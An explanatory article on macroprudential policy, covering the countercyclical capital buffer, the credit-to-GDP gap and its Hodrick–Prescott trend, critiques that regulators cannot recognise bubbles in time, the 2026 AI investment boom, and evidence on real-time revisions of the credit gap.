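# Knowledge and timing critiques of macroprudential policy

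## What macroprudential policy is and what it asks regulators to judge

Macroprudential policy is regulation that aims to keep the financial system as a whole stable. Most older banking rules are microprudential, meaning that they try to keep each individual firm sound. Macroprudential policy deals with systemic risk, the risk that many parts of the system fail together and that its ordinary functions, such as lending, stop. Public authorities watch for signs that this risk is growing, tighten the rules on banks and borrowers while it grows, and loosen them when trouble comes.

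People used the terms "microprudential" and "macroprudential" loosely for years. Andrew Crockett, then head of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Swiss-based institution that serves central banks, tried to define them in a speech to bank supervisors, *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (Crockett, 2000). He compared the financial system to a portfolio of securities. A microprudential supervisor gives each security equal and separate attention, while a macroprudential supervisor cares how the whole portfolio does. To the macroprudential supervisor, a large bank therefore matters more than a small one, and the main danger is many banks getting into trouble at once. On this view, the occasional failure of a single bank is tolerable, and a supervisor who tries to prevent every failure protects banks too much.

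Some emerging economies already had tools of this kind, but most rich countries adopted them only after the financial crisis of 2007–09. The International Monetary Fund, the BIS and the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial regulators from the large economies, reviewed countries' experience with these tools in *Elements of Effective Macroprudential Policies* (2016). They warned that many countries had not yet run such a policy through a full cycle of boom and bust.

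### Why safe banks can add up to an unsafe system

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its owners have at stake, and it takes losses before depositors do. *A Macroprudential Approach to Financial Regulation* (Hanson, Kashyap and Stein, 2011) gives the example of a bank with $100 of assets and $6 of capital, which the regulator checks once a quarter. The assets lose no more than 6 percent of their value in 99.5 percent of quarters, so $6 of capital limits the chance of failure in any quarter to 0.5 percent.

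Now the bank loses $2, which leaves it with $4 of capital. To get back to a 6 percent capital ratio, it can either raise $2 from investors or keep the $4 and shrink its assets to $66.67. Shrinking means getting rid of about $31 of assets because of a $2 loss. A microprudential regulator has no reason to prefer either option, because both return the chance of failure to 0.5 percent.

If only this bank is in trouble, the regulator is right not to worry, because other banks buy its assets and take on its borrowers. But suppose every bank holds the same mortgage securities and takes the same loss. They all sell the same securities at the same time, and the price drops because the natural buyers are selling too. If it drops by only 1 percent, the bank loses another 67 cents on the assets it kept, its capital falls to $3.33, and it has to shrink to about $55.56. The other banks have to shrink too,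 which pushes the price down again. Although each bank is following its rule and acting prudently, their combined sales cause the losses they were trying to avoid.

In *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* (2009), Brunnermeier, Crockett, Goodhart and colleagues call it a fallacy of composition to believe that safe banks must make a safe system. The risk in the example is endogenous, meaning that it comes from participants' reactions to one another and to the rules. Such risk can also arise without sales of securities. Crockett pointed out that a bank does well to lend more carefully in a recession, but if all banks do so, the economy weakens further and their existing loans go bad.

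Hanson, Kashyap and Stein give two reasons why banks don't guard against this themselves. Before a crisis, short-term debt is cheaper than capital, and a bank that relies on it does not bear the losses that its later selling causes other holders of the same assets. Once a bank is in trouble, much of the benefit of fresh capital goes to its existing creditors, so its shareholders would rather it shrink than raise capital. Banks therefore enter a crisis with too little capital and then shrink too much. An authority can reduce both problems by making banks build up extra capital beforehand and letting them use it during the crisis.

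### Fixed tools and tools that vary over time

Some macroprudential tools stay in place whatever the state of the economy. For example, authorities require more capital from banks whose failure would damage the whole system, and they limit how much financial firms can lend to one another. These structural tools deal with how risk is spread across firms at a given time, and authorities can apply them without knowing whether a boom is under way.

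Time-varying tools do depend on that knowledge. The case for them rests on the view, set out in Crockett's speech, that risk grows in good years and becomes visible in bad ones, so banks should build their defences in the good years. He also noted that the usual measures of risk look best near the peak, when asset prices are high, losses are low, and lenders charge little extra for risky loans. He thought the turning point was essentially unpredictable and argued that this was a reason to prepare for it early.

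The two time-varying tools that matter most here are the countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB) and limits on mortgage lending. The CCyB is extra bank capital that an authority can require as risk builds and release in a downturn. Among the mortgage limits, a loan-to-value limit caps the loan as a share of the house price, a loan-to-income limit caps it as a multiple of the borrower's income, and a debt-service-to-income limit caps repayments as a share of income. The buffer makes lenders more resilient, and the mortgage limits mainly do the same for borrowers. IMF-FSB-BIS also found that such limits have a fairly strong effect on how much people borrow.

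Authorities can set a mortgage limit loosely, as Ireland and the United Kingdom did, so that it affects few borrowers at first and restricts more of them only if lending gets riskier. They can also ease the limit later. In 2025 the Financial Policy Committee, the Bank of England's macroprudential body, let lenders offer more mortgages that are large relative to income. HM Treasury, the finance ministry, welcomed the change in its *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026) and asked the committee to consider how the limit could do more for home ownership without harming financial stability.

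### How the countercyclical capital buffer works

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international standards for banks, introduced the CCyB in 2010. Banks measure it against their risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. Every bank has to meet a minimum capital requirement, plus a buffer that stays the same in good times and bad. The CCyB is additional to both. It consists entirely of common equity, which is mostly ordinary shares and profits the bank has kept. According to the Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB)*, a bank that falls short of the buffer can keep operating but faces limits on dividends and other payouts.

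Each country chooses who sets the rate. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) lists the arrangements in use: a central bank or supervisor, a political authority such as the finance ministry, or several bodies acting through a committee. One body can also advise while another decides. Under the Danish arrangement described in the Systemic Risk Council's *The countercyclical capital buffer*, the council recommended a rate and a government minister decided.

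Whichever authority sets the countercyclical capital buffer follows much the same steps. The Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026) contains the current rules. The authority reviews the evidence, ideally every quarter, and picks a rate between zero and 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets. Other countries must apply that rate to their own banks' lending in the authority's country. The authority can set a rate above 2.5 percent for its own banks, but other countries don't have to apply the excess to theirs. A bank that lends in several countries holds a buffer equal to the weighted average of their rates. For example, a bank with half its lending in a country at 2 percent and half in a country at zero holds 1 percent.

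Regulators normally announce an increase up to 12 months before it takes effect, because banks need time to raise capital or save it out of profits. Cyprus's central bank gave the full year's notice when it decided on a rate of 1.5 percent on 14 January 2025. The rate came into force on 14 January 2026, as the business site CBN reported in *Central Bank of Cyprus keeps countercyclical capital buffer at 1.5%*.

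A cut in the requirement takes effect at once. Banks already hold the capital, so they can use it to absorb losses and keep lending, whereas without the cut they would have to shrink to meet the requirement. The Basel Committee advises authorities to announce how long they expect the release to last, because a bank that fears a quick reversal will hesitate to use the capital. The Committee places no general restriction on how banks use it, but a supervisor can stop a bank from paying it out to shareholders when that would be imprudent.

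The main purpose is to keep banks able to lend through a bust. A higher buffer may also slow the boom by making credit more expensive, which the Committee treats as a welcome side effect. By that standard, an authority can succeed without stopping a credit boom, provided the banks come out of it with enough capital to keep lending.

### The credit-to-GDP gap and the buffer guide

To give authorities a common starting point, the Committee picked one indicator. The credit-to-GDP ratio compares what households and non-financial firms owe with the country's annual output. It covers bonds and loans from any kind of lender, at home or abroad, and leaves out government debt. The credit-to-GDP gap is that ratio minus its estimated long-run trend, in percentage points:

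gap = credit-to-GDP ratio − trend

The trend is a smooth line through the ratio's past values, calculated with a standard statistical procedure called the Hodrick–Prescott filter. One setting controls how smooth the line is. Economists often set it to 1,600 for quarterly data on ordinary business cycles. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) prescribes 400,000, because credit cycles last much longer and the line should not follow each one. The calculation for any date uses only data up to that date.

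The Committee had compared the gap with other indicators, including output growth, house and share prices, bank profits and credit spreads (the extra interest that risky borrowers pay). It judged that the gap had been the best single signal before past crises, but the gap's reliability during a boom is still disputed.

The buffer guide turns the gap into a suggested rate. Up to a gap of 2 points the guide is zero. From a gap of 10 points upwards it is 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets. In between it rises in a straight line:

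guide (%) = 2.5 × (gap − 2) / 8

Suppose private debt is 156 percent of GDP and the trend is 150 percent. The gap is 6 points, halfway between the two thresholds, so the guide gives 2.5 × 4 / 8 = 1.25 percent. A bank with risk-weighted assets of €400 billion, all in that country, would need €5 billion of extra capital. Between the thresholds, each further point of gap adds €1.25 billion to the requirement, so if statisticians estimate the trend 2 points too low, the requirement will be €2.5 billion too high.

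Authorities do not have to adopt the number. Most countries practise guided discretion, in which the authority starts from a published indicator and then uses its judgement to decide. The Basel Committee conceded that the guide "does not always work well in all jurisdictions at all times". For instance, the ratio rises when GDP falls, even if nobody has borrowed more, and the trend is poor at capturing turning points. Authorities therefore also look at indicators such as house prices, banks' funding costs and how easily borrowers are meeting their debts. They are supposed to publish the gap regularly and explain how they interpreted it.

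The rate a regulator sets can differ widely from the rate the formula gives. BTA, Bulgaria's national news agency, reported in *Bulgaria's Central Bank Keeps Countercyclical Capital Buffer Rate for Banks at 2%* that the central bank kept its buffer at 2 percent for the last quarter of 2026, although the country's credit-to-GDP ratio was below its trend. The formula gives a guide of zero when the ratio is below trend, but the bank also considered credit growth, borrowing levels, the housing market and the economic outlook. Some countries now keep a positive neutral rate, which is a CCyB above zero that applies even when the authority judges risks to be neither low nor high.

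### Four judgements and three objections

An authority that runs a time-varying tool has to make four judgments, whatever formula or procedure it follows.

1. Is there a build-up of risk at all? Credit can outgrow the economy because lenders have become careless, or because more people in a developing country have got access to banks. The ratio rises in both cases.
2. How large is it? The answer decides how much capital banks will need, and too high a figure has a cost as well, since it can make loans dearer for no good reason.
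3. When should tightening start? With a year's notice, the authority has to act about a year before the banks need the capital.
4. When should it release the buffer? Credit growth often slows only after the stress has begun, so an authority that waits for it may be late. Market prices react much faster, but they also jump in scares that pass. The Danish Systemic Risk Council saw grounds for release when the original risks had faded, when a crisis looked imminent, and when one had already begun. Telling the second of those from a few bad weeks in the markets is hard.

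Someone could accept everything above about selling spirals and still doubt that any authority can make these judgements well. Critics have three main objections.

The first critique is that authorities cannot tell a dangerous boom from a healthy one while it is happening, and by the time they can, it is too late for a slow-acting measure to help. The second is that politics will tempt even an authority that sees the danger to wait, because voters, ministers and banks all like a boom and can put pressure on whoever has the discretion to end it. The third is that fixed rules, which would take the decision out of political hands, are too crude to replace judgement, because they rely on a few imperfect indicators and banks can learn to work around them.

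## Whether anyone can recognise a bubble before it bursts

Some people who doubt that authorities can foresee a dangerous boom conclude that authorities should not try to steer the credit cycle at all. Their argument has four steps.

1. To steer the cycle, an authority has to tell dangerous booms from harmless ones while they are still going on.
2. No authority can do that reliably.
3. An authority that acts anyway will do more harm than good, because it will hold back healthy booms, miss some dangerous ones and unsettle markets with its mistakes.
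4. So authorities should not try to steer the cycle.

Critics defend step 2 with three claims that they often treat as one. The first is that nobody can observe what an asset is really worth, so a boom and a bubble look alike. The second is that the relevant knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and no central body can collect it. The third is that people respond to whatever the authority measures, so old warning signs stop working.

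How much better research or data would help depends on which of these is true. If value is only hard to observe, better research might one day help. If the knowledge is scattered and partly unspoken, more data would help much less. And if people respond to the measure, an indicator that has worked well can fail once an authority starts relying on it.

### Nobody can observe fundamental value

An asset's fundamental value is the price that its future income would justify. In a bubble, the price rises far above that value and later collapses. Nobody can observe that value in advance because it depends on future income, so a boom based on good prospects looks much like one based on wishful thinking.

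The economist Barry Eichengreen recalled in *Why we need more effective macroprudential policy* (republished by the World Economic Forum in 2015) that Alan Greenspan, a former head of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, doubted that policymakers could reliably identify bubbles. Frydman and Goldberg's *Financial Markets and the State* (2009) reports that Greenspan's successor, Ben Bernanke, opposed pricking bubbles early because no one knows assets' fundamental values.

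In *Monetary Policy, Bubbles, and the Knowledge Problem*, Posen (2011) quantified the difficulty of recognising a bubble. Then a member of the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, he was criticising "leaning against the wind", the policy of raising interest rates to restrain a boom in asset prices. He and two colleagues listed the booms and busts in house and share prices in 17 developed economies since the 1970s, using two methods. The growth method counts a boom when prices rise unusually fast for a sustained period. The trend method counts one when prices stay far above a trend line, which is calculated with the same kind of filter as the trend in the credit-to-GDP gap.

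| Market and method | Booms | Bust within two years | Share of booms | Break-even ratio of benefit to cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing, growth method | 42 | 16 | 38% | 2.6 |
| Housing, trend method | 30 | 11 | 37% | 2.7 |
| Shares, growth method | 50 | 12 | 24% | 4.2 |
| Shares, trend method | 51 | 13 | 25% | 3.9 |

Most booms did not end in a prompt bust. Posen concluded that an authority reacting to prices alone would stop several harmless booms for every dangerous one. His counts support this for shares, with about three harmless booms for each one that ended in a bust, but not for housing, where the ratio was less than two to one. He also found that share-price booms tended to go with good economic growth over several years, while housing booms did not, even when no bust followed. An authority that restrains a housing boom by mistake therefore probably gives up less growth than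 one that restrains a stock-market boom.

The last column of the table comes from a simple calculation. Suppose an authority tightens in every boom. It pays a cost *c* each time, and it gains a benefit *b* only in the share *p* of booms that end in a bust. Tightening is worthwhile if

p × b > c

For housing, *p* is about 0.38, so the benefit has to be at least 2.6 times the cost. The counts cannot settle step 3 by themselves because they don't measure *b* and *c*, which depend on the tool. Higher interest rates hit the whole economy. Sweden's central bank began raising rates in 2010 to contain financial excesses, and Eichengreen notes that the country soon slid into deflation. Extra bank capital may make some loans more expensive, which is probably a much smaller cost if the boom turns out to be healthy.

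Posen ended by saying that his argument should also worry supporters of discretionary macroprudential policy, since it concerns the ability to recognise booms and not the choice of tool. That is fair as a defence of step 2. It doesn't carry over to step 3, where the choice of tool matters a great deal. (The calculation also assumes that tightening comes early enough to help, and Posen doubted this too, because most share-price booms lasted two years or less.)

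He and his colleagues also looked for signals of coming booms and busts. Few of their indicators predicted more than half. Low interest rates, which many people blame for bubbles, did poorly, while growth in business investment and the balance of trade and income with other countries did somewhat better. Yet Posen pointed out that earlier researchers had done much better at predicting banking and currency crises in emerging markets, where several indicators had picked up a high proportion of them. Perhaps it is easier to tell that a financial system is heading for trouble than that a price is wrong.

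Eichengreen replies to Greenspan that central bankers cannot know for sure when inflation is about to take off either, but they still set interest rates using their best guess. If uncertainty justified doing nothing about booms, it would also justify doing nothing about inflation.

The inflation example shows that an authority can act sensibly under uncertainty, but not that authorities know enough about booms to do so. Danielsson (2016), in *The fatal flaw in macropru*, pointed out that monetary policy has a single measure, inflation, and two tools that economists have studied for decades. Systemic risk has no such measure. A central bank also finds out within a few years whether it misjudged inflation, whereas a country can go decades between banking crises, so its authorities get few chances to learn from their mistakes.

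Recognising a bubble may not require knowing an asset's precise value, though. A buyer may be unsure whether a house is worth €300,000 or €350,000 but fairly confident that €700,000 is too much. Frydman and Goldberg agreed with the sceptics that neither economists nor markets can get asset prices exactly right, and they saw price swings as part of how markets search for good investments. But they thought some swings clearly went too far. They compared the German mark's dollar exchange rate with the rate at which goods would cost the same in Germany and the United States. In every decade from the 1970s on, they found at least one swing of more than 40 percent away from that benchmark, lasting three years or more. Other benchmarks were possible, and nobody could say exactly how wide the range of sensible ones was, but Frydman and Goldberg still thought a cautious government could dampen the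 extremes.

### The knowledge lies scattered among market participants

The economist Friedrich Hayek developed this argument in the 1930s and 1940s, in a debate about whether planners could run an economy without markets. Each person knows things about their own circumstances that nobody else knows. Much of that knowledge is tacit, meaning people can act on it but cannot write it down. For example, a loan officer may sense that a builder is in trouble well before the accounts show it. Other knowledge, such as the lowest cost at which a firm can make something, does not exist until firms compete.

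O'Driscoll (2016), in *Monetary Policy and the Knowledge Problem*, applied this to central banks. He argued that to offset shocks to the economy, a central bank would have to gather all those scattered pieces of information, much as a central planner would, and he thought this impossible. Milton Friedman, whom he discussed alongside Hayek, held the milder view that officials with discretion will inevitably make mistakes and that their attempts to stabilise the economy can destabilise it. Friedman wanted a simple rule for the money supply, but he allowed for action against a clear and present danger. His view therefore allows some intervention in a very dangerous boom, if anyone can identify one.

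The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, republished a commentary that uses Hayek's argument to criticise macroprudential policy. The commentator thought such policy assumes "omniscient regulators" and mainly criticised a speech by Alex Brazier, then a senior financial stability official at the Bank of England. Brazier had said that clairvoyance was not a reasonable standard for regulators. He saw their job as working out how bad a downturn could be, not predicting whether one was coming. The commentator found this contradictory, since regulators seem to need a view of where the cycle is to use a tool meant to lean against it.

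Brazier's distinction is a real one. A supervisor can estimate how much banks would lose if house prices fell by a third without having any opinion on whether they will fall. That is a judgement about fragility, and it doesn't require knowing the right price of a house. The commentator still has a point about tools that vary over time. An authority that raises a buffer this year and not last year must believe that something has changed. But the change could be that households owe more or that banks have come to depend on the same lenders, and an authority can observe such things without forecasting a crash. (The commentary also wrongly describes the CCyB, which depends on risk-weighted assets, as a requirement that ignores how risky a bank's assets are.)

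Hayek's argument is also weaker here than it was against central planning, because individual participants lack some of the knowledge that matters. In an example from Bernanke, which the economist John Cochrane quoted on his blog, an examiner finds that a bank relies heavily on short-term borrowing. Whether that threatens the wider system depends on whether similar firms rely on it too, whether they all borrow from the same few lenders, and what they would have to sell if the lending stopped. The bank's managers know their own loans far better than any official does, but they can't answer those questions. An authority that collects data from every bank can at least begin to answer them. In the selling spiral that Hanson, Kashyap and Stein described, the damage came from all the banks holding the same securities, which no single balance sheet would have shown.

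Cochrane doubted that anyone in our lifetimes would have precise answers to Bernanke's questions. He is probably right, but a rough answer may be enough to decide whether banks need another percentage point of capital. A more serious difficulty is that an authority can only add up the exposures reported to it.

Market prices are a poor guide to systemic risk because the usual measures of risk look best near the peak of a boom, as Crockett noted. Stellinga (2019), in *The open-endedness of macroprudential policy*, cites later BIS research that calls this a paradox of instability. A follower of Hayek might reply that market prices already pool what everyone knows, but if the danger comes from everyone being too optimistic at once, measures based on those prices will reflect that optimism.

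### Warning signs stop working when people respond to them

Stellinga studied why regulators promised so much after the crisis but left the question of when to use the new tools so open. He read the policy documents and, in 2016, interviewed regulators and bank representatives. He attributed much of this openness to the nature of systemic risk, whereas other scholars had blamed lobbying or institutional inertia. Systemic risk is endogenous, he argued, in that people's beliefs about the future affect what happens. Finance also keeps changing, so each crisis looks different from the last, and a small change can tip the system from calm to collapse.

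Stellinga's most telling case is the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that watches for such risks. An outside review in 2013 recommended that it publish a quarterly "heat map", colour-coded by level of risk. The ESRB started work on the maps, but two years later decided to keep them for internal use. An official told Stellinga that many of the indicators had turned green just when the staff were most worried, because the thresholds were based on past crises.

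This is good evidence that finance changes faster than the indicators do, but weaker evidence that people game them, since nobody outside the ESRB could respond to a map it never published. Most of what Stellinga collected on gaming consists of warnings. One regulator told him that if authorities put a single indicator at the centre of their policy, market participants' reactions would make it useless over time. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control.

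The Lucas critique is broader. A relationship that economists estimate under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Horváth and Wagner discuss this problem in *Macroprudential policies and the Lucas Critique*, which the Cato commentator singled out as the only one of 19 papers at a central-bank seminar to question the basics of the approach. For example, banks might learn that the authority will release the CCyB whenever many of them get into trouble together. A bank would then be worse off in trouble alone than in trouble with the others, so it would have less reason to avoid the investments they are all making. Data from before the buffer existed would not show this effect.

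Historical evidence also suggests that markets work around restrictions. In 1929 the Federal Reserve pressed its member banks not to lend to stockbrokers, and in 2006 it discouraged them from lending to commercial property developers. Eichengreen writes that other lenders stepped in both times. An authority that watched only bank lending might have thought its policy was working.

Regulators can partly protect themselves by looking at many indicators, which are harder to game than one. The Bank of England's committee had a list of eighteen. But with that many indicators, it is hard to say in advance what would lead the committee to act, or afterwards whether it should have acted. The indicators are also hard to judge. If a signal stops predicting crises after authorities begin to act on it, one cannot tell from the data whether people have learned to evade it or the authorities have prevented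 the crises.

But endogenous risk does not justify leaving the rules alone, because banks adapt to fixed requirements too, and finance changes whether or not an authority responds. An authority that keeps capital requirements where they are is betting that the amount of capital that was enough in the past will still be enough as the system changes. Stellinga still thought it a significant improvement that supervisors now look at the system as a whole, and he expected standing limits on borrowing to help. He also wanted more variety among banks and in the rules for them, so that less would depend on supervisors spotting trouble in time.

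### Cochrane's case for humility

Cochrane combined these arguments in the Wall Street Journal in 2013, when people were urging the Federal Reserve to look for bubbles and stop them. He pointed out that the Fed did not act on the technology bubble of the 1990s or the housing bubble that followed, and that European bank regulators failed to notice that government debt might be a problem. The first lesson he drew from monetary policy was humility. He wrote that "the science of 'bubble' management is, so far, imaginary" and that attempts to fine-tune a poorly understood system soon go wrong.

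Cochrane's example was the belief that low interest rates cause bubbles. Standard economics, he argued, treats the level of interest rates and the extra return that investors demand for risk as separate things. Historically, that extra return has been high in recessions, when interest rates were low, which is the opposite of what we would expect if low rates caused bubbles. To connect the two, economists have to assume imperfections in how financial institutions work. Jeremy Stein, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, had given a speech about such imperfections. Cochrane called it thoughtful but said it also showed how little anyone knew.

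Stein had drawn a different conclusion from the same ignorance. He thought that when uncertainty is high, policymakers should accept a lower standard of evidence rather than wait for decisive proof that a market has overheated, because doing nothing is also a decision that can do harm. Eichengreen similarly says that the 2008–09 crisis showed how expensive it is to clean up after a bubble bursts. Waiting for proof makes sense only if mistaken action is a worse error than mistaken inaction. To judge that, an authority needs estimates of the costs of each, as in the inequality above.

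Cochrane still wanted the government to act. He thought it should sharply limit the short-term debt that lenders can suddenly refuse to renew, so that the financial system could live through bubbles without a crisis. He argued that this is much easier than diagnosing bubbles. A related proposal, from a Cato Institute paper, is to raise capital standards and then gradually remove the public guarantees that encourage banks to take risks.

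Cochrane and Brazier both gave up on predicting crashes and wanted banks that could survive one, but they disagreed about whether an official should be able to change the size of the cushion as conditions change. The knowledge objection is very strong against an authority that tries to find the right price of shares or houses and push the market towards it. It is much weaker against a permanent cushion, which doesn't require anyone to recognise a boom. The CCyB lies between the two, and how far the objection applies to it depends on how much its rate is supposed to move.

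### The AI investment boom of 2026

The boom in AI investment is a chance to test these claims while nobody knows how it will end. In October 2024 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee described the valuations of shares and other assets as "stretched" and open to a sharp correction, as FXStreet's *BoE FPC* (2024) reported. In December 2025 it called many valuations "materially stretched", particularly those of technology companies involved in AI, according to Townsend's *Bank of England flags heightened risks to UK financial system* (2025).

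By November 2026 AI shares had become very volatile. The companies in the Nasdaq composite, a US share index with many technology firms, lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week and then recovered part of it. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026) reported the Bank's judgement that even after the recent falls, valuations still looked too high on some measures and depended heavily on AI producing the profits that investors expected. So the committee had been giving much the same warning for two years. It may well have been right about prices all along, but an authority could not have used the warning to predict when they would fall.

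Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expected the companies that run the largest data centres to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before and about 8 percent of all bonds from financially solid companies. It also reports that the Bank put the data centre companies' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at over $4 trillion. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area had become more likely to spread to others. In circular financing, a chipmaker might invest in an AI company that then spends the money on the chipmaker's chips.

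The Bank was not claiming that AI companies are worth less than their share prices. It listed how much AI investment would add to future earnings among the things that were uncertain. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, had said earlier that month that AI investment could threaten stability if markets overvalued the returns, profits arrived late or public trust weakened, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). The Bank therefore agreed with Greenspan and Posen that it did not know the companies' fundamental value.

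An authority can observe signs of fragility, such as rising borrowing, without deciding what any share is worth. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) notes a substantial increase in borrowing in equity markets. But the AI boom shows that fragility can also be hard to judge. Some of the borrowing goes through separate companies, which the technology firms support with leases and guarantees, and the Bank said that such arrangements make it harder to assess whether the firms could meet their future liabilities. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) similarly says that circular financing makes it hard to tell how much real demand there is. Stellinga described this kind of change, in which new forms of finance grow up during the boom and the old measures cover them badly.

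Posen's findings give some reason to leave this boom alone. Share-price booms end in busts less often than housing booms do, tend to coincide with economic growth, and have historically accompanied new technology. The growing use of debt raises more concern, because when borrowers can't pay, the losses spread to their lenders.

The committee did not use the CCyB to lean against the boom. It held the rate at 2 percent in October 2024 and again in March 2026, when it acknowledged that global economic risks had increased. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) gives as its reasons that banks had enough capital and that there was no evidence they were holding back loans to protect it. The committee kept the rate at 2 percent again in November 2026 so that banks would have room to absorb unexpected shocks, according to Yicai's *英国央行：将逆周期缓冲资本率维持在2%不变*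 (2026).

On the same day that it warned that several risks could hit at once, the committee said that bank supervisors would consult on lower capital requirements for the major banks' lending within the UK. The change would bring requirements into line with a benchmark of about 13 percent of risk-weighted assets, which the committee had cut from about 14 percent in December 2025. The committee added that going much further "would risk financial instability", as Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026) reported.

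A critic could say that the committee's warnings did not change what it did. The committee could answer that its job was to keep British banks able to lend, that the banks were strong enough to do so, and that the CCyB was already at 2 percent, the rate it thought right for normal times. Either way, it was not trying to pop a bubble. A higher CCyB would also have done little to restrain this one, because the buffer applies to banks, and much of the money for AI comes from bond markets and private investment funds.

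## How well excess credit can be measured while it builds

Economists can partly test the claim that nobody recognises a dangerous boom in time. Many countries have decades of data on credit and output, so researchers can estimate the credit-to-GDP gap for, say, 2003 using only the data available then, and compare it with an estimate for the same year using current data. Early estimates of the gap were often badly wrong, but high readings came before banking crises more often than chance would explain.

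### How the filter draws the trend

The Hodrick–Prescott filter, which supplies the trend in the credit-to-GDP gap, draws a line that stays close to the data but bends as little as possible. Write r for the credit-to-GDP ratio in a quarter and m for the trend in the same quarter. The filter picks the values of m that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ (rₜ − mₜ)² + λ Σ [(mₜ₊₁ − mₜ) − (mₜ − mₜ₋₁)]²

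The first part of the sum grows as the trend moves away from the data, and the second grows when the trend's slope changes from one quarter to the next. The smoothing parameter, λ, sets the weight of the second part relative to the first. If λ were zero, the trend would follow the data exactly and the gap would always be zero, while an infinitely large λ would make the trend a straight line.

At the Basel smoothing setting of 400,000, the trend line is very stiff. Changing its slope by 0.01 points per quarter adds 40 to the sum the filter minimizes, as much as missing the data by 6.3 points in one quarter. At 1,600, the usual setting for business cycles, the same change in slope adds only as much as a miss of 0.4 points.

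The Basel Committee set the smoothing parameter for its credit trend at 400,000, assuming that credit cycles last about four times as long as business cycles. The scaling rule multiplies 1,600, the standard value for quarterly business-cycle data, by the fourth power of four, which gives 409,600, or roughly 400,000. The parameter affects how much credit counts as excess. At this value the trend changes slowly, so most of a ten-year boom appears as a gap between credit and its trend. A lower value would let the trend rise with the boom and make much of it look normal.

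### Why the latest value is the least reliable

Data on both sides constrain a trend value in the middle of the series, and that value appears in three of the bends in the second part of the sum, whereas the last value has data on only one side and appears in one bend.

Suppose the credit-to-GDP ratio has climbed quickly for two years. The filter will treat most of that rise as trend if the ratio keeps climbing for another ten years, but as a temporary excess if the ratio falls back. The authority has to set the buffer before anyone has the data to tell which will happen.

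The Basel calculation for each date uses only data up to that date, a method economists call a one-sided filter, so every official reading is an end point. A two-sided filter also uses later data, so its estimate for a given date settles only years afterward.

In the earlier example, a gap of 6 points gave a buffer of 1.25 percent, and one bank needed €5 billion of extra capital. Five years later, the authority runs the filter again. Debt has kept growing, and the longer series raises the trend for the original date from 150 to 155 percent of GDP. The gap for that date is now 1 point, and the guide gives a buffer of zero. The debt and GDP figures for that date have not changed, so the entire €5 billion requirement resulted from the lower initial estimate of the trend.

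### Edge and Meisenzahl's test on American data

Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), two economists at the Federal Reserve, measured how large such revisions have been in practice in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*. They collected 63 vintages of the US credit-to-GDP ratio, dating from the second quarter of 1995 to the last quarter of 2010. A vintage is the whole series as it stood at a particular date, before later corrections.

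They calculated the gap in three ways. For the real-time estimate, they ran the filter on each vintage of the data and kept the last value, which is what an authority would have seen. For the final estimate, they used the full 2010 vintage, with data on both sides of each date. For the "quasi real-time" estimate, they used the corrected 2010 figures but cut them off at the date in question. The quasi real-time gap was about as far from the final gap as the real-time gap was, so most of the error came from estimating the trend without later data, rather than from corrections to the data.

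This finding let them drop the vintages and study a longer period, from 1980 to 2010, with the quasi real-time gap. They tried eleven ways of drawing the trend. Three of them show the range of results:

| Trend | Size of revisions relative to the final gap | Correlation with the final gap | Quarters with the wrong sign | High early readings that stayed high | High final readings visible early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
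| Basel filter (λ = 400,000) | 0.74 | 0.73 | 27% | 40% | 91% |
| Business-cycle filter (λ = 1,600) | 1.19 | 0.41 | 38% | 15% | 33% |
| Straight line | 0.26 | 0.97 | 11% | 39% | 100% |

A "high" reading here is one in the top tenth. For most methods, the revisions were between three-quarters and one and a half times the size of the gap, so Edge and Meisenzahl concluded that the two were of the same order of magnitude. The Basel filter's revisions were at the smaller end of that range, but its early reading had the wrong sign in more than 25% of quarters and was on average about 2.5 points too high.

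The last two columns matter most for policy. When credit was very high by the final estimate, the Basel gap had nearly always been high at the time too. But only 40 percent of the gap's very high early readings remained very high later. An authority following the gap would rarely have missed an excess, but would often have seen one that later disappeared.

Waiting a few more quarters would not have helped much, because revisions in the first year were only about a fifth of the size of the credit-to-GDP gap and most of the correction came later. A straight-line trend produced much steadier estimates, but Edge and Meisenzahl did not recommend it. The ratio does not keep returning to a fixed line, so measuring it against one creates cycles that aren't there.

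### What the false signals might have cost

Several methods initially showed excessive credit in the last quarter of 2001 and the second quarter of 2003, but the final estimates did not. Edge and Meisenzahl asked what would have happened if regulators had acted on the initial estimates by requiring another 2 percentage points of capital.

Nearly all American banks met the 10 percent capital ratio that regulators treated as "well capitalized", but the large banks were only just above it. Raising the requirement to 12 percent in late 2001 would have left the banks $24.4 billion short. If they wanted to keep an extra percentage point as a safety margin, as banks often do, the shortfall would have been $58.8 billion.

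The next step was to turn missing capital into missing loans. For the low estimate, Edge and Meisenzahl took the $24.4 billion and used a finding that banks cut lending by $1.86 for each dollar of capital they lack. For the high estimate, they used $3.16 for each dollar that regulators required and $1.86 for each dollar of the safety margin:

| False signal | Low estimate of lending lost | High estimate of lending lost |
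|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2001 | $45 billion | $141 billion |
| Second quarter of 2003 | $53 billion | $162 billion |

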